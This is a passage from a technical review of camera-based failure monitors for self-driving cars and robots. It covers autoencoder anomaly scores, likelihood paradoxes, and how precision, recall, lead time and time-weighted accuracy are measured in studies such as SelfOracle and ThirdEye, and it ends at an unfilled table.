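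The best version reached an F1 score of 97%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, but this doesn't change F1. In another network, with β at 1, using five selected variables instead of all 30 raised the F1 score from 86% to 96% and cut the computing time from about 400 milliseconds per image to 74, just under the 77 milliseconds between frames.

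The monitor could also indicate what had changed. When the car entered a road with unfamiliar buildings and traffic lights, the overall score rose at once, while the variables most sensitive to rain and brightness stayed below their alarm level. But the evidence is thin. Each test scene lasted only 20 seconds, the car moved at half a metre per second, and the researchers tuned the alarm settings on trial runs. In a preliminary test on real street photographs, the monitor flagged 65 of 70 anomalous images and none of 30 normal ones. The training scenes had both traffic and pedestrians, while the anomalous images had only one or the other, a difference that poses little danger.

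### Images that are too easy to reproduce

Some images are easy to reproduce because they contain little detail. Yamaç and colleagues trained autoencoders on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested them on degraded ones. Their variational autoencoder's squared error was roughly a ninth as large on strongly blurred photographs as on sharp ones, because the blur had removed the fine detail that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. Their plain autoencoder reproduced both sharp and blurred photographs almost perfectly, so its error hardly distinguished them.

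Fog and darkness also remove detail. They may still raise the error if the overall colours are unfamiliar, as in SelfOracle's night-time lap, but a developer can't rely on that.

Yamaç and colleagues propose a remedy called push-pull training. They take a normal image s, add a disturbance such as blur or noise to get s̃, and pass s̃ through the autoencoder to get an output ŝ. Besides the usual reconstruction loss, training then minimises:

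d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d is a distance between images. The first term pulls the output towards the clean image. The second pushes it away from the disturbed one until the two are far enough apart, with α setting how far. The autoencoder thus learns to reproduce the disturbed image badly, without any examples of real anomalies. The AUROC values were:

| Degradation | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Push-pull autoencoder |
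|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Underwater | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The improvement extends to some conditions not used in training, such as rain and underwater images. It seems to extend less well to new objects. When the normal data were photographs of one kind of animal or vehicle and the anomalies were photographs of nine other kinds, push-pull training reached an average AUROC of only 0.71. The theory also provides little assurance for kinds of disturbance not used in training. The approach looks promising for weather, but the paper doesn't test it on a vehicle.

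### Likelihood scores

A variational autoencoder can also estimate an image's likelihood, meaning how probable the image is under the distribution the network has learned. This score can miss anomalies too, although it seems more principled than the reconstruction error. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that unfamiliar images often get high likelihoods. They trained several kinds of model, including variational autoencoders, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to CIFAR-10 itself.

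The clearest figures come from Glow, a flow model that computes likelihoods exactly. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, it needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to describe new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for images of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely than the kind of image it was trained on. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect in a simplified flow model largely to the mean and variance of the pixel values, which are a poor guide to what an image shows. A set of plain images can score well simply because its pixels vary less.

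*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still reports an AUROC below 0.10 for flow models on this pair of datasets. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the main fixes since 2019. Likelihood ratios compare the model's likelihood with that of a second model that captures only general image statistics. Complexity corrections adjust the likelihood for how simple an image is, measured for instance by its compressed file size. Typicality tests flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

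The repairs can help a lot in one condition and fail in another. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested likelihood ratios on images of house numbers at different brightness levels. One version had an AUROC of 0.95 at normal brightness and 0.995 at a fifth of it, but 0.31 at 1.8 times normal. Another stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 except on the darkest images, where it fell to 0.65. A car's camera often passes between shade and direct sun, so a score that depends this much on brightness would be hard to use.

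The idea behind typicality tests is easy to apply to reconstruction error. A monitor could raise an alarm when the error is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high, which should catch many of the blurred photographs above. However, false alarms from both thresholds would count toward the same limit.

### Harmless detail and small objects

The point (1, 0) in the linear example shows the opposite fault, a high error for an input close to normal. In camera images, this happens with detail such as gravel, leaves or the sharp edges of shadows, which the latent space is too small to encode. A change in lighting can also cause it. Suppose a monitor has SelfOracle's average normal error of 0.038 and a threshold of 0.056, and the whole scene becomes brighter by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the autoencoder reproduces the scene at its old brightness, the error rises by about 0.15², or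 0.023, which sets off the alarm even though the driving network might steer well in the brighter light.

A small but critical object can have almost no effect on the reconstruction error. In an image of 320 by 160 pixels, a distant pedestrian measuring 10 by 20 pixels covers about 0.4% of the area. If the autoencoder erases the pedestrian completely and every value in that patch is off by 0.5, the squared error there is 0.25, but the error for the whole image rises only from 0.038 to about 0.039. That increase is much smaller than the usual variation between normal images. The pedestrian would have to fill about 8% of the image for the error to reach the threshold, and by then the car may be too close to stop.

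One remedy is to score an image by its largest errors instead of its average error. *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025) uses the mean of the ten largest errors, computed on features from a network already trained to recognise objects, so each error describes a patch of the image instead of a single pixel. This probably helps, because the ten largest errors among raw pixels would often lie along harmless sharp edges, such as lane markings. Even so, a score based on a few patches is more sensitive to any small oddity, including litter and puddles.

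### Restricting what the autoencoder can reproduce

The most direct remedy is to limit the autoencoder's ability to reproduce anomalies, usually by making the latent space smaller. When Denouden and colleagues trained on images of the digit 2 and used reconstruction error alone, the AUROC fell from 0.90 with 4 latent dimensions to 0.70 with 64. When they trained on 1s, it stayed at 0.998 or above at every size they tried. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so almost any other digit contains something the network hasn't learned to reproduce.

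*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) found that a plain autoencoder with the best latent size beat autoencoders that constrained the latent space in more complicated ways. But a small latent space doesn't guarantee good detection. Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders with only two latent numbers could still miss anomalies badly, and when Yamaç and colleagues increased the number from two to nine, the AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) reports that autoencoders without a bottleneck can perform better than those with one, since they don't learn to copy every input as easily as researchers had assumed.

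The number of latent values is a poor measure of how much information passes through an autoencoder. In principle, a single real number with enough decimal places could encode a whole image. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds noise to the latent values, both in training and in use, which limits how many bits of information they can carry. Developers could then compare this limit across networks.

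Memory-augmented autoencoders, which Gong and colleagues proposed in 2019, restrict the decoder's input instead. The network stores a set of typical codes from the normal data, and the decoder receives only combinations of these, so its reconstruction of an unfamiliar image should resemble a familiar one. According to Bouman and Heskes, this can limit how well the network reproduces anomalies, but it also makes the network reproduce normal images much worse and harder to train. In a comparison by Yamaç and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the memory-augmented autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.585, almost the same as an ordinary variational autoencoder's 0.583.

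Choosing among these designs requires testing them on anomalies. *Rethinking Autoencoders* selected its best latent size from the test results, and *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, describes this reliance on test results as a general and unsolved problem. A developer of a driving monitor who has only nominal data can't choose the size this way. Simulated fog or rain can stand in for real anomalies, but a latent size that works well for fog may work poorly for an unfamiliar object on the road.

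## How are precision, recall and lead time measured?

Testing a monitor requires recordings of failures and a rule for deciding which alarms were correct. In Stocco and Calzana's own test, with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, SelfOracle caught 55% of the DAVE-2 car's failures (recall), and 37% of its alarms were correct (precision). Grewal and colleagues later tested it at the same setting, with the same driving network and in extreme weather taken from the original study, and measured 95% recall and 72% precision.

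The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference, because the later test counted alarms closer to the failure, where prediction is easier, and counted false alarms only in ordinary sunny driving. They may not explain all of it, because the two sets of recordings overlap but aren't identical.

### Windows and whole flights

Stocco and Calzana divide each recorded drive into windows of 30 frames, or about 3 seconds. The last 50 frames before a failure are the reaction period, which gives a driver or safety system time to respond. The 30 frames before the reaction period are the anomalous window, where the monitor should raise its alarm. After each failure, they ignore 60 frames while the car recovers. The remaining windows are normal, and any alarm in them counts as false.

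At 10 frames per second, an alarm counts as correct if it comes five to eight seconds before the failure. This favors warnings that leave time to act, so an alarm two seconds before a crash gets no credit. But an alarm raised in thickening fog nine seconds before a crash counts as false, even though it might have prevented the crash.

The rule also excludes any failure that occurs fewer than 140 frames after the previous one, because the recovery period, the anomalous window and the reaction period must fit between them. This is probably why the paper's totals for the variational autoencoder cover only 526 of the 765 collisions and road departures in its dataset. The missing failures presumably come from the stretches where the car drove worst.

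Stocco and Calzana also leave out repeated false alarms, because they assume that the first one would already have started a safety response. At the 5% setting, in drives with added bad weather or darkness, the results for the variational autoencoder cover 8,649 normal windows, while those for a monitor that never raised an alarm cover 16,242. If repeated alarms account for the whole gap, the variational autoencoder raised alarms in about 53% of normal windows, compared with the reported 12%, and counting them all lowers its precision from 28% to about 4%. The 12% rate is closer to how often a false alarm begins, and the 53% rate is closer to how much of the time the alarm is on.

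Grewal and colleagues instead score windows 1, 2 and 3 seconds before each failure. Their description doesn't make it entirely clear whether the windows are separate one-second slices or grow from one second to three. Separate slices seem more likely, since recall usually falls with distance from the failure, while a growing window would tend to catch more. This scoring method shows how quickly a monitor's performance declines as the time before failure increases, but gives no credit for a warning that comes more than three seconds before the failure and then stops.

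According to their method section, they count false alarms only on nominal drives. This measures how often the monitor would disturb a driver in ordinary weather, but it leaves out false alarms in unusual conditions that the car handles well. A monitor that raised an alarm throughout every foggy drive would have perfect precision if it raised none in sunny weather. For failures in bad weather, the rule therefore can't distinguish a failure predictor from an ordinary anomaly detector. In Stocco and Calzana's test at the 1% setting, the false alarm rate was 0.2% in nominal conditions but 5.2% in safe windows under altered conditions.

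Grewal and colleagues partly make up for this by including deliberately faulty driving networks that fail in sunny weather, where a camera monitor can't use the weather as a sign of failure. However, they say in their discussion of the results that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, which contradicts the method section.

To test Superialist, Khatiri and colleagues gave each flight a single safety label. Three of them looked at plots of the flights and chose each label by majority vote. They labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. They disagreed on 10.5% of flights in one test set and 6.5% in the other, so a difference of a few percentage points between two monitors may mean little.

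Labels for whole flights are easy to understand and don't require anyone to decide when the danger began. But they give almost no information about timing. The flights last about two minutes on average, judging by the number of windows, and an alarm at any point apparently counts for the whole flight, even if it comes long before the danger or has nothing to do with it. Ten false alarms in one safe flight also count as one.

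Whole-flight scoring can still penalize false alarms heavily. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm in each of the 50 or so windows in a flight, and the windows were independent, about 40% of safe flights would contain at least one false alarm.

### How much credit should one alarm earn?

Researchers who detect anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, have long disputed a similar rule called point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced and many researchers use. If a detector flags a single reading within an anomalous stretch, the whole stretch counts as detected. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the argument for this rule, which is that a human operator who receives one alert can examine the data and find the rest of the anomaly.

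The adjustment can greatly change a score without changing the alarms. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79, precision from 0.75 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

With point adjustment, even random alarms can score well. Suppose anomalies make up 10% of the readings and come in stretches of 500, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance of at least one alarm in a given stretch is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, so recall after point adjustment is about 99%, precision is 92% and F1 is 95%. Without the adjustment, recall is 1%, precision is 10% and F1 is 2%.

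Kim and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in 2022. According to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), they showed that random scores can reach a nearly perfect F1. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that random guessing can even outscore leading models.

SelfOracle also counts one alarm for a whole window, but it applies this rule to normal driving as well as to anomalies. A monitor that flagged frames at random would raise alarms in normal windows about as often as in anomalous ones, which would make its lack of skill obvious. Point adjustment, by contrast, extends a correct alarm to the whole anomalous stretch but counts false alarms one reading at a time.

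Researchers have proposed several replacements:

- PA%K, which Kim and colleagues proposed, adjusts a stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) computes F1 at different values of K and uses the area under the resulting curve, which avoids having to choose one value.
- A delay limit counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within its first k readings.
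- Another version credits only the readings after the first correct alarm, so a late alarm earns less.
- Time-aware precision and recall, which *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes, combine a score for detecting the anomaly at all with a score for how much of it the alarms cover.

These rules all score alarms raised during an anomaly, but a failure predictor has to raise its alarm before the failure. Of these rules, the delay limit is probably the most useful for a vehicle, because an alarm raised at the end of a long foggy stretch may come after a crash.

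Lyu tested on six public benchmarks whether random detectors could still get high scores under the newer measures. With a single attempt, they rarely could. Under PA%K and measures based on precision and recall, a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 2% of the series. When only the best of three attempts counted, random detectors reached that level on a quarter of the series under affiliation-F1. Under measures based on the ROC curve, explained below, they needed about ten attempts to do so. Extra attempts hardly changed the results under PA%K and the precision-recall measures, except on one benchmark.

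Selecting the best of many attempts also affects results for driving monitors. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 versions of one of their own monitors and 30 of another, and reported the three best of each. For SelfOracle, they used the best version from earlier work. Such selection raises the scores of monitors with real skill less than those of random ones, but it still favours the newer monitors unless researchers choose the versions on separate recordings.

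### The effect of the base rate

Suppose a test contains 10,000 windows and 100 of them precede a failure. A monitor with 80% recall gives 80 correct alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also gives 495 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless windows, so its precision is 80/575, or 14%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% leaves about 50 false alarms and raises precision to 62%.

In general:

precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

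where r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate. When failures are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends mainly on how f compares with r · b. In the example, r · b is 0.8%, so a false alarm rate of 5% is far too high.

The example also assumes an unrealistically high failure rate, which inflates precision. If each window lasts 3 seconds, the 10,000 windows cover a little over eight hours, with a failure every five minutes. An hour contains 1,200 such windows, so a 1% false alarm rate means 12 false alarms an hour. If the vehicle failed once every 100 hours, there would be about 1,200 false alarms for each failure, and precision would be below 0.1%.

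Stocco and Calzana's results show the same effect. They tested SelfOracle on several driving networks, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, which steers from a sequence of images. At the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder's results were:

| | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scored windows that precede a failure | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Recall | 76% | 81% |
| False alarm rate | 13.4% | 9.6% |
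| Precision | 33% | 20% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The monitor caught a larger share of Chauffeur's failures and raised false alarms in a smaller share of Chauffeur's normal windows, but its precision was much lower because Chauffeur failed less often. With fewer failures to detect, correct alarms made up a smaller share of all alarms. The same monitor can therefore have lower precision on a safer vehicle.

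Precision depends on how common unsafe flights are, so precision in a deliberately difficult test doesn't carry over to everyday use. Superialist's best precision for unsafe flight, 74%, comes from a test set in which a quarter of the flights were unsafe. It raised false alarms on 42 of the 404 safe flights, or about 10%. If recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same but only one flight in 100 were unsafe, precision would be about 8%. The false alarm rate might well be lower on easier flights, but it would have to be much lower to keep precision at 74%.

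### ROC and precision-recall curves

Recall and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under this curve is the AUROC. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds.

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had an area under the ROC curve of 0.924 across all the driving networks, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.320. The ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because it plots recall, the share of dangerous windows flagged, against the false alarm rate, the share of normal windows flagged. With ten times as many normal windows of the same kind, the curve would stay the same, but there would be ten times as many false alarms, so precision would fall.

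An AUROC of 0.924 means that, on average, 7.6% of normal windows score higher than a dangerous window. In the example, that is about 750 of the 9,900 normal windows. The monitor may therefore have to raise hundreds of false alarms to catch a typical failure. The ROC area also gives false alarm rates above 50%, which no driver would accept, as much weight as those below 50%.

Random scores give a ROC area of about 0.5 whatever the base rate, but a precision-recall area roughly equal to the base rate. In Stocco and Calzana's test, the base rate is about 3% if all normal windows count, so a precision-recall area of 0.320 is about ten times the chance level, though still too low for a driver to trust most alarms. Comparing precision-recall areas from tests with different base rates can mislead, as the results for DAVE-2 and Chauffeur show. For a single system, a precision-recall curve measured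 at a realistic base rate is a better guide than a ROC curve to what users will experience.

### Giving recall more weight

A single score is convenient for comparing monitors. The F1 score treats precision and recall equally, but a missed failure can be a crash, while a false alarm may only slow the car. Safety studies therefore often give recall more weight. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gives the general formula:

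F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. Grewal and colleagues set β to 3:

F₃ = 10 · P · R / (9 · P + R)

The weighting is easier to see in terms of counts:

F₃ = 10 · TP / (10 · TP + 9 · FN + FP)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FN the number of missed failures and FP the number of false alarms. In F3, a missed failure adds as much to the denominator as nine false alarms. With 80 correct alarms, 20 missed failures and 495 false alarms, F1 is 0.24 and F3 is 0.54.

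A monitor can have a high F3 score even when its precision is very low. Grewal and colleagues also tested ThirdEye, a monitor that uses the driving network's attention maps. Its average F3 was 66%, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

F3 also depends on how many harmless windows a test includes. A monitor that always raises an alarm has 100% recall, and its precision equals the base rate, which is the share of windows that precede a failure. Its F3 is 0.91 at a base rate of 50%, 0.53 at 10% and 0.09 at 1%. An F3 of 0.66 might therefore be impressive at a base rate of 1%, but at 50% it is worse than a permanent alarm.

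A correction for chance could help here. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which allowing more tolerance around each anomaly raises scores even when detection hasn't improved. It compares each score V with the expected score of a random detector:

adjusted score = (V − V_random) / (V_max − V_random)

The same formula would work with a permanent alarm as the baseline. At a base rate of 10%, a permanent alarm has an F3 of about 0.53, so an F3 of 0.66 would become (0.66 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.28.

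### What counts as lead time

Researchers use "lead time" for several different measurements. One is how well a monitor predicts failures a fixed number of seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana use this measure when they claim to predict failures up to six seconds in advance. They lengthened the reaction period to as much as 60 frames, which moved the anomalous window further from the failure, and found that the area under the precision-recall curve fell only slightly. Their claim doesn't mean that the first alarm typically came six seconds before a crash.

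Stocco and Calzana warn that the small decline could partly reflect their tracks, where the added weather built up gradually. A monitor that only detects heavy fog will do about equally well at every horizon for as long as the fog lasts, but its alarm shows only that conditions are bad, not that a crash is close.

Another measurement is the mean time from the first alarm to the failure. Superialist's first warning came on average 50.2 seconds before the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle in one test set, and 42.4 seconds before in the other. The "up to 50 seconds" in the paper's abstract appears to be the higher of these averages, and some warnings came much earlier. In one flight, the first alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off and the drone entered the unsafe area at about 300 seconds. In between, it hovered in a small space and turned to look for a path. That flight's 210 seconds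 of warning add about as much to the total behind the mean as four typical flights.

Mean lead time normally includes only the failures that the monitor caught, so a worse monitor can score higher. Suppose there are ten failures. Monitor A catches two of them, each 10 seconds ahead. Monitor B catches the same two equally early, and six more 3 seconds ahead. The six extra catches lower B's mean lead time to 4.75 seconds, while A's is 10.

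A better measurement is the share of all failures that the monitor warns of early enough:

share warned in time = (failures with a first alarm at least L seconds ahead) / (all failures)

If the vehicle needs 2 seconds, A's share is 20% and B's is 80%. A developer who doesn't yet know how much time the vehicle needs can plot the share over a range of L. The denominator includes missed failures, so missing the difficult ones doesn't raise a monitor's share.

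*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with robot arms, using monitors that aren't autoencoders. For a robot controlled by a network called OpenVLA, the monitor with the longest average lead caught only 12.3 of 75 failures, averaged over repeated runs. Its alarms came, on average, 10% of the run's length before the failure began. The paper's own monitor, ReAP, had an average lead of 8% but caught 60.9 failures. A language model estimated when each failure began, so the leads are approximate.

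Lead time can be misleading unless it is reported with the false alarm rate. A monitor that sounds an alarm continuously from the start of every drive has the longest possible lead time and warns of every failure that leaves time for a warning. In Liu and colleagues' tests with another robot controller, π₀, the monitor Diff-DAgger gave the earliest alarms, on average 16% of the way through a failed run, and caught 59.4 of 60 failures (99% recall). But its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was only 0.531, which implies false alarms on about 93% of successful runs. To compare lead times fairly, researchers should first set each monitor's threshold to give the same false alarm rate.

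### Time-weighted accuracy

Some recent studies combine accuracy and lead time in one number. Liu and colleagues use balanced time-weighted accuracy, following work by Römer and colleagues from 2025:

bTWA = ½ · [ (1/N_fail) · Σᵢ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + N_quiet/N_success ]

Here tᵢ is the time of the first alarm, Tᵢ is the length of the run, N_fail is the number of failed runs, N_success is the number of successful runs and N_quiet is the number of successful runs without an alarm. The sum covers only the failures that the monitor caught, but it is divided by N_fail, so each missed failure counts as zero. A monitor that catches every failure halfway through the run and never raises a false alarm scores ½ · (0.5 + 1) = 0.75.

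A monitor that always raises an alarm at the start has a time-weighted accuracy of 0.5, because it gets full marks for failures and none for successes. A monitor that never raises an alarm also scores 0.5. Diff-DAgger scored 0.454 with π₀, below both, which correctly reflects how little value its early alarms had. Weighting by time can also change which monitor looks best. With OpenVLA, the monitor FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP (0.81 compared with 0.77), but its time-weighted accuracy was lower (0.56 compared with 0.70) because its alarms came late.

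The formula gives early alarms a higher score even when nothing has gone wrong yet. If a robot drops an object without warning 90% of the way through a run, a monitor that raises an alarm immediately scores 0.1 for that failure, while a false alarm at the start of the same run would score almost 1. The formula also gives failed and successful runs equal weight as groups, so, like the ROC curve, it does not reflect the base rate of failures.

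This measure suits robots that repeat a task of roughly fixed length. How much warning a driver needs has little to do with the length of the drive, yet an alarm 5 seconds before a crash would score 0.5 in a 10-second recording and less than 0.01 in a 10-minute one. A version for driving would have to measure time back from the failure and stop giving extra credit once the warning was early enough.

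## How well do camera monitors predict driving failures?

In simulation, camera monitors based on autoencoders catch most failures in severe weather. They are much worse at predicting failures in clear weather, when the images look normal and the fault lies in the driving network. The main evidence comes from three studies that appeared between 2019 and 2024. All three used Udacity's driving simulator, and Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella worked on each.

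### SelfOracle in bad weather

Stocco, Calzana, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella tested SelfOracle in 72 two-lap simulations, one for every combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. The networks were DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. The conditions were ordinary sun, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-and-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. The rain, snow and fog varied between light and heavy in a 60-second loop. When a car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back on the track. The cars failed 765 times, an average of more than five times per lap.

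For comparison, Stocco and Calzana also tested the input check from DeepRoad, a tool for testing driving networks. They wrote their own version because DeepRoad's code wasn't available. DeepRoad uses VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, to turn each image into a long list of features, then compresses the list to three numbers. An image's score is its average distance to the most similar training images.

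The results below combine all three driving networks. The setting is the false alarm rate that the threshold aims for in nominal driving.

| Monitor | Setting | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate, altered conditions | False alarm rate, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 28% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 32% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 30% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
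| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 34% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 12% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 21% | 11% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

In sun, the stricter setting cut the variational autoencoder's false alarm rate from 4.6% to 0.2%. With three-second windows, that is a drop from about 55 false alarms an hour to two or three. In altered conditions the rate fell only by about half, and precision hardly improved. The monitor correctly flagged unfamiliar images, but Stocco and Calzana explain that the added weather was often too mild to cause a failure.

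SelfOracle uses only camera images, so it would give the same score to a car that handles fog well and to one that is about to leave the road in fog. This is partly why its precision was lower on Chauffeur, the best driving model, which had 121 scored failures against 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch.

The threshold mattered a lot for some of the other autoencoders. The deep autoencoder had an area under the ROC curve of 0.911, close to the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but it caught only 11% of failures at the 1% setting. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at that setting.

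The study's headline result, 77% recall, is for a target false alarm rate of 5%. The introduction to the preprint by Stocco and Calzana reports this recall with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving, but the preprint's table gives 4.6%. At a target of 1%, recall is 56%. The version published in 2020 has the same results, but its introduction no longer mentions the 1% figure.

The length of the weather loop supports Stocco and Calzana's own warning about the six-second result. Six seconds is only a tenth of the loop, so an alarm that measured only how hard it was raining might have done about as well. That alarm would have been a useful baseline, because beating it would show that the autoencoder detected more than the severity of the weather.

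DeepRoad is an easier baseline to beat. The variational autoencoder at its 1% setting had both higher recall and a lower false alarm rate than DeepRoad at 5%, so it was better however one weighs missed failures against false alarms. DeepRoad also took about 45 milliseconds per prediction, versus 3 for the autoencoders, and its prediction time grows with the number of training images. To limit that time, Stocco and Calzana gave it only 3,000 of their 124,638 images. This is five times as many as DeepRoad's developers used, but the small sample may still have contributed to its poor results.

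### ThirdEye and attention maps

A car can fail while its camera images look normal, for example because its driving network has learned badly. To catch such failures, a monitor can examine an attention map, also called a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. An early study, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict a driving network's steering errors, and counted errors of more than five degrees as unsafe. The second network predicted errors better from saliency maps than from camera images.

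Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor on the same idea that needs no examples of errors. It makes 20 copies of the camera image and adds random noise to each. For each copy, it calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle, and then it averages the 20 results:

h(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∂f(x + εᵢ)/∂x

Here f is the driving network, x is the image, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i and n is 20. Averaging is necessary because a slight change to a single image can sharply change its map.

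The researchers tried three ways to turn a map into a score. The first is the map's average brightness, on the theory that attention is more spread out when the network is having trouble. The second is the error of a variational autoencoder trained to reproduce maps from normal driving. The third is the average change between consecutive maps, because rapidly shifting attention could signal trouble. The printed formula for this third score sums increases and decreases without taking absolute values, so it equals the change in average brightness. If attention moved from the lane markings to the trees without changing in total, the score would be zero. The software may compute the score differently.

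They tested ThirdEye on 349 failures by DAVE-2 in three sets of recordings:

- **Extreme weather:** recordings from the SelfOracle study, with changes in both weather and lighting.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at ten levels of intensity, without the darker sky.
- **Faulty networks:** 20 laps in ordinary sun by versions of DAVE-2 that a tool called DeepCrime had deliberately damaged, for example by mislabelling training data or choosing a poor learning rate. These laps produced 66% of the failures.

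With both monitors at a 5% setting, the version of ThirdEye based on changes between maps had an average recall of 99% and a precision of 44%, compared with 86% and 31% for SelfOracle. Recall differed most on the faulty networks, where ThirdEye caught nearly every failure and SelfOracle caught 74%.

In one of these failures, a faulty DAVE-2 missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. ThirdEye's score exceeded its threshold a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's error exceeded its threshold only afterwards, because the camera images had looked like normal driving until then.

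ThirdEye's near-perfect recall on faulty networks may be partly an artefact of the test. The researchers fitted its threshold on laps by an undamaged DAVE-2 and counted false alarms on nominal laps. If a damaged network's attention maps always look abnormal, ThirdEye would raise alarms throughout the lap and catch every failure, and none of the extra alarms would count as false. It would have detected a faulty network without predicting when that network would fail. Recall hardly changed between one and three seconds before a failure, which fits this reading. Stocco and colleagues attribute this stability to the high uncertainty that these networks always have. At the missed bend, however, the score spiked shortly before the failure, which suggests that ThirdEye can predict when at least some failures will happen.

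How SelfOracle combined the errors from individual frames also had a large effect. When it used the highest error in each window, it caught 97% of the faulty-network failures one second ahead, 70% two seconds ahead and 54% three seconds ahead. When it used the average error, which is closer to the original design, it caught 59%, 9% and 3% at the same intervals. The rise in error in these recordings was probably brief, so averaging diluted it.

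The paper's comparison of F3 scores exaggerates ThirdEye's advantage in extreme weather. It reports 80% for ThirdEye and 33% for SelfOracle, an improvement of 142%. But SelfOracle's average precision and recall in those conditions were 23% and 87%, which imply an F3 of about 68%. With that value, ThirdEye's advantage falls to about 18% in extreme weather and from 49% to about 24% across all three sets. Most of the remaining overall advantage comes from the faulty networks.

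### Ensembles and dropout

Grewal and colleagues tested two methods that measure how much several predictions for the same image disagree. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. In familiar situations they should steer alike, and in unfamiliar ones their answers should drift apart. The score is the variance of their steering angles:

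u = (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where sᵢ is the angle from network i, s̄ is the average angle and N is the number of networks. Suppose five networks give angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees. The average is 5 and the variance is 0.4. If they give −10, 0, 5, 12 and 18 degrees, the average is still 5, but the variance is about 94.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from one network by running it repeatedly, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. The best version switched off 5% of the neurons and ran the network 32 times per image.

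The researchers compared both methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures from the same three sets of recordings. They report each monitor at its best setting, which was 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles. This table gives recall at one, two and three seconds before the failure:

| Recordings | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Dropout | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
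|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 100, 96, 89% | 93, 95, 93% | 93, 100, 96% | 100, 100, 100% | 100, 100, 100% |
| Moderate weather | 98, 91, 62% | 87, 75, 62% | 100, 86, 63% | 100, 97, 70% | 100, 100, 70% |
| Faulty networks | 82, 49, 41% | 99, 97, 91% | 100, 98, 88% | 100, 96, 81% | 100, 97, 81% |

The next table gives average precision and, in the last row, the average F3 score:

| Recordings | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Dropout | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
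|---|---|---|---|---|---|
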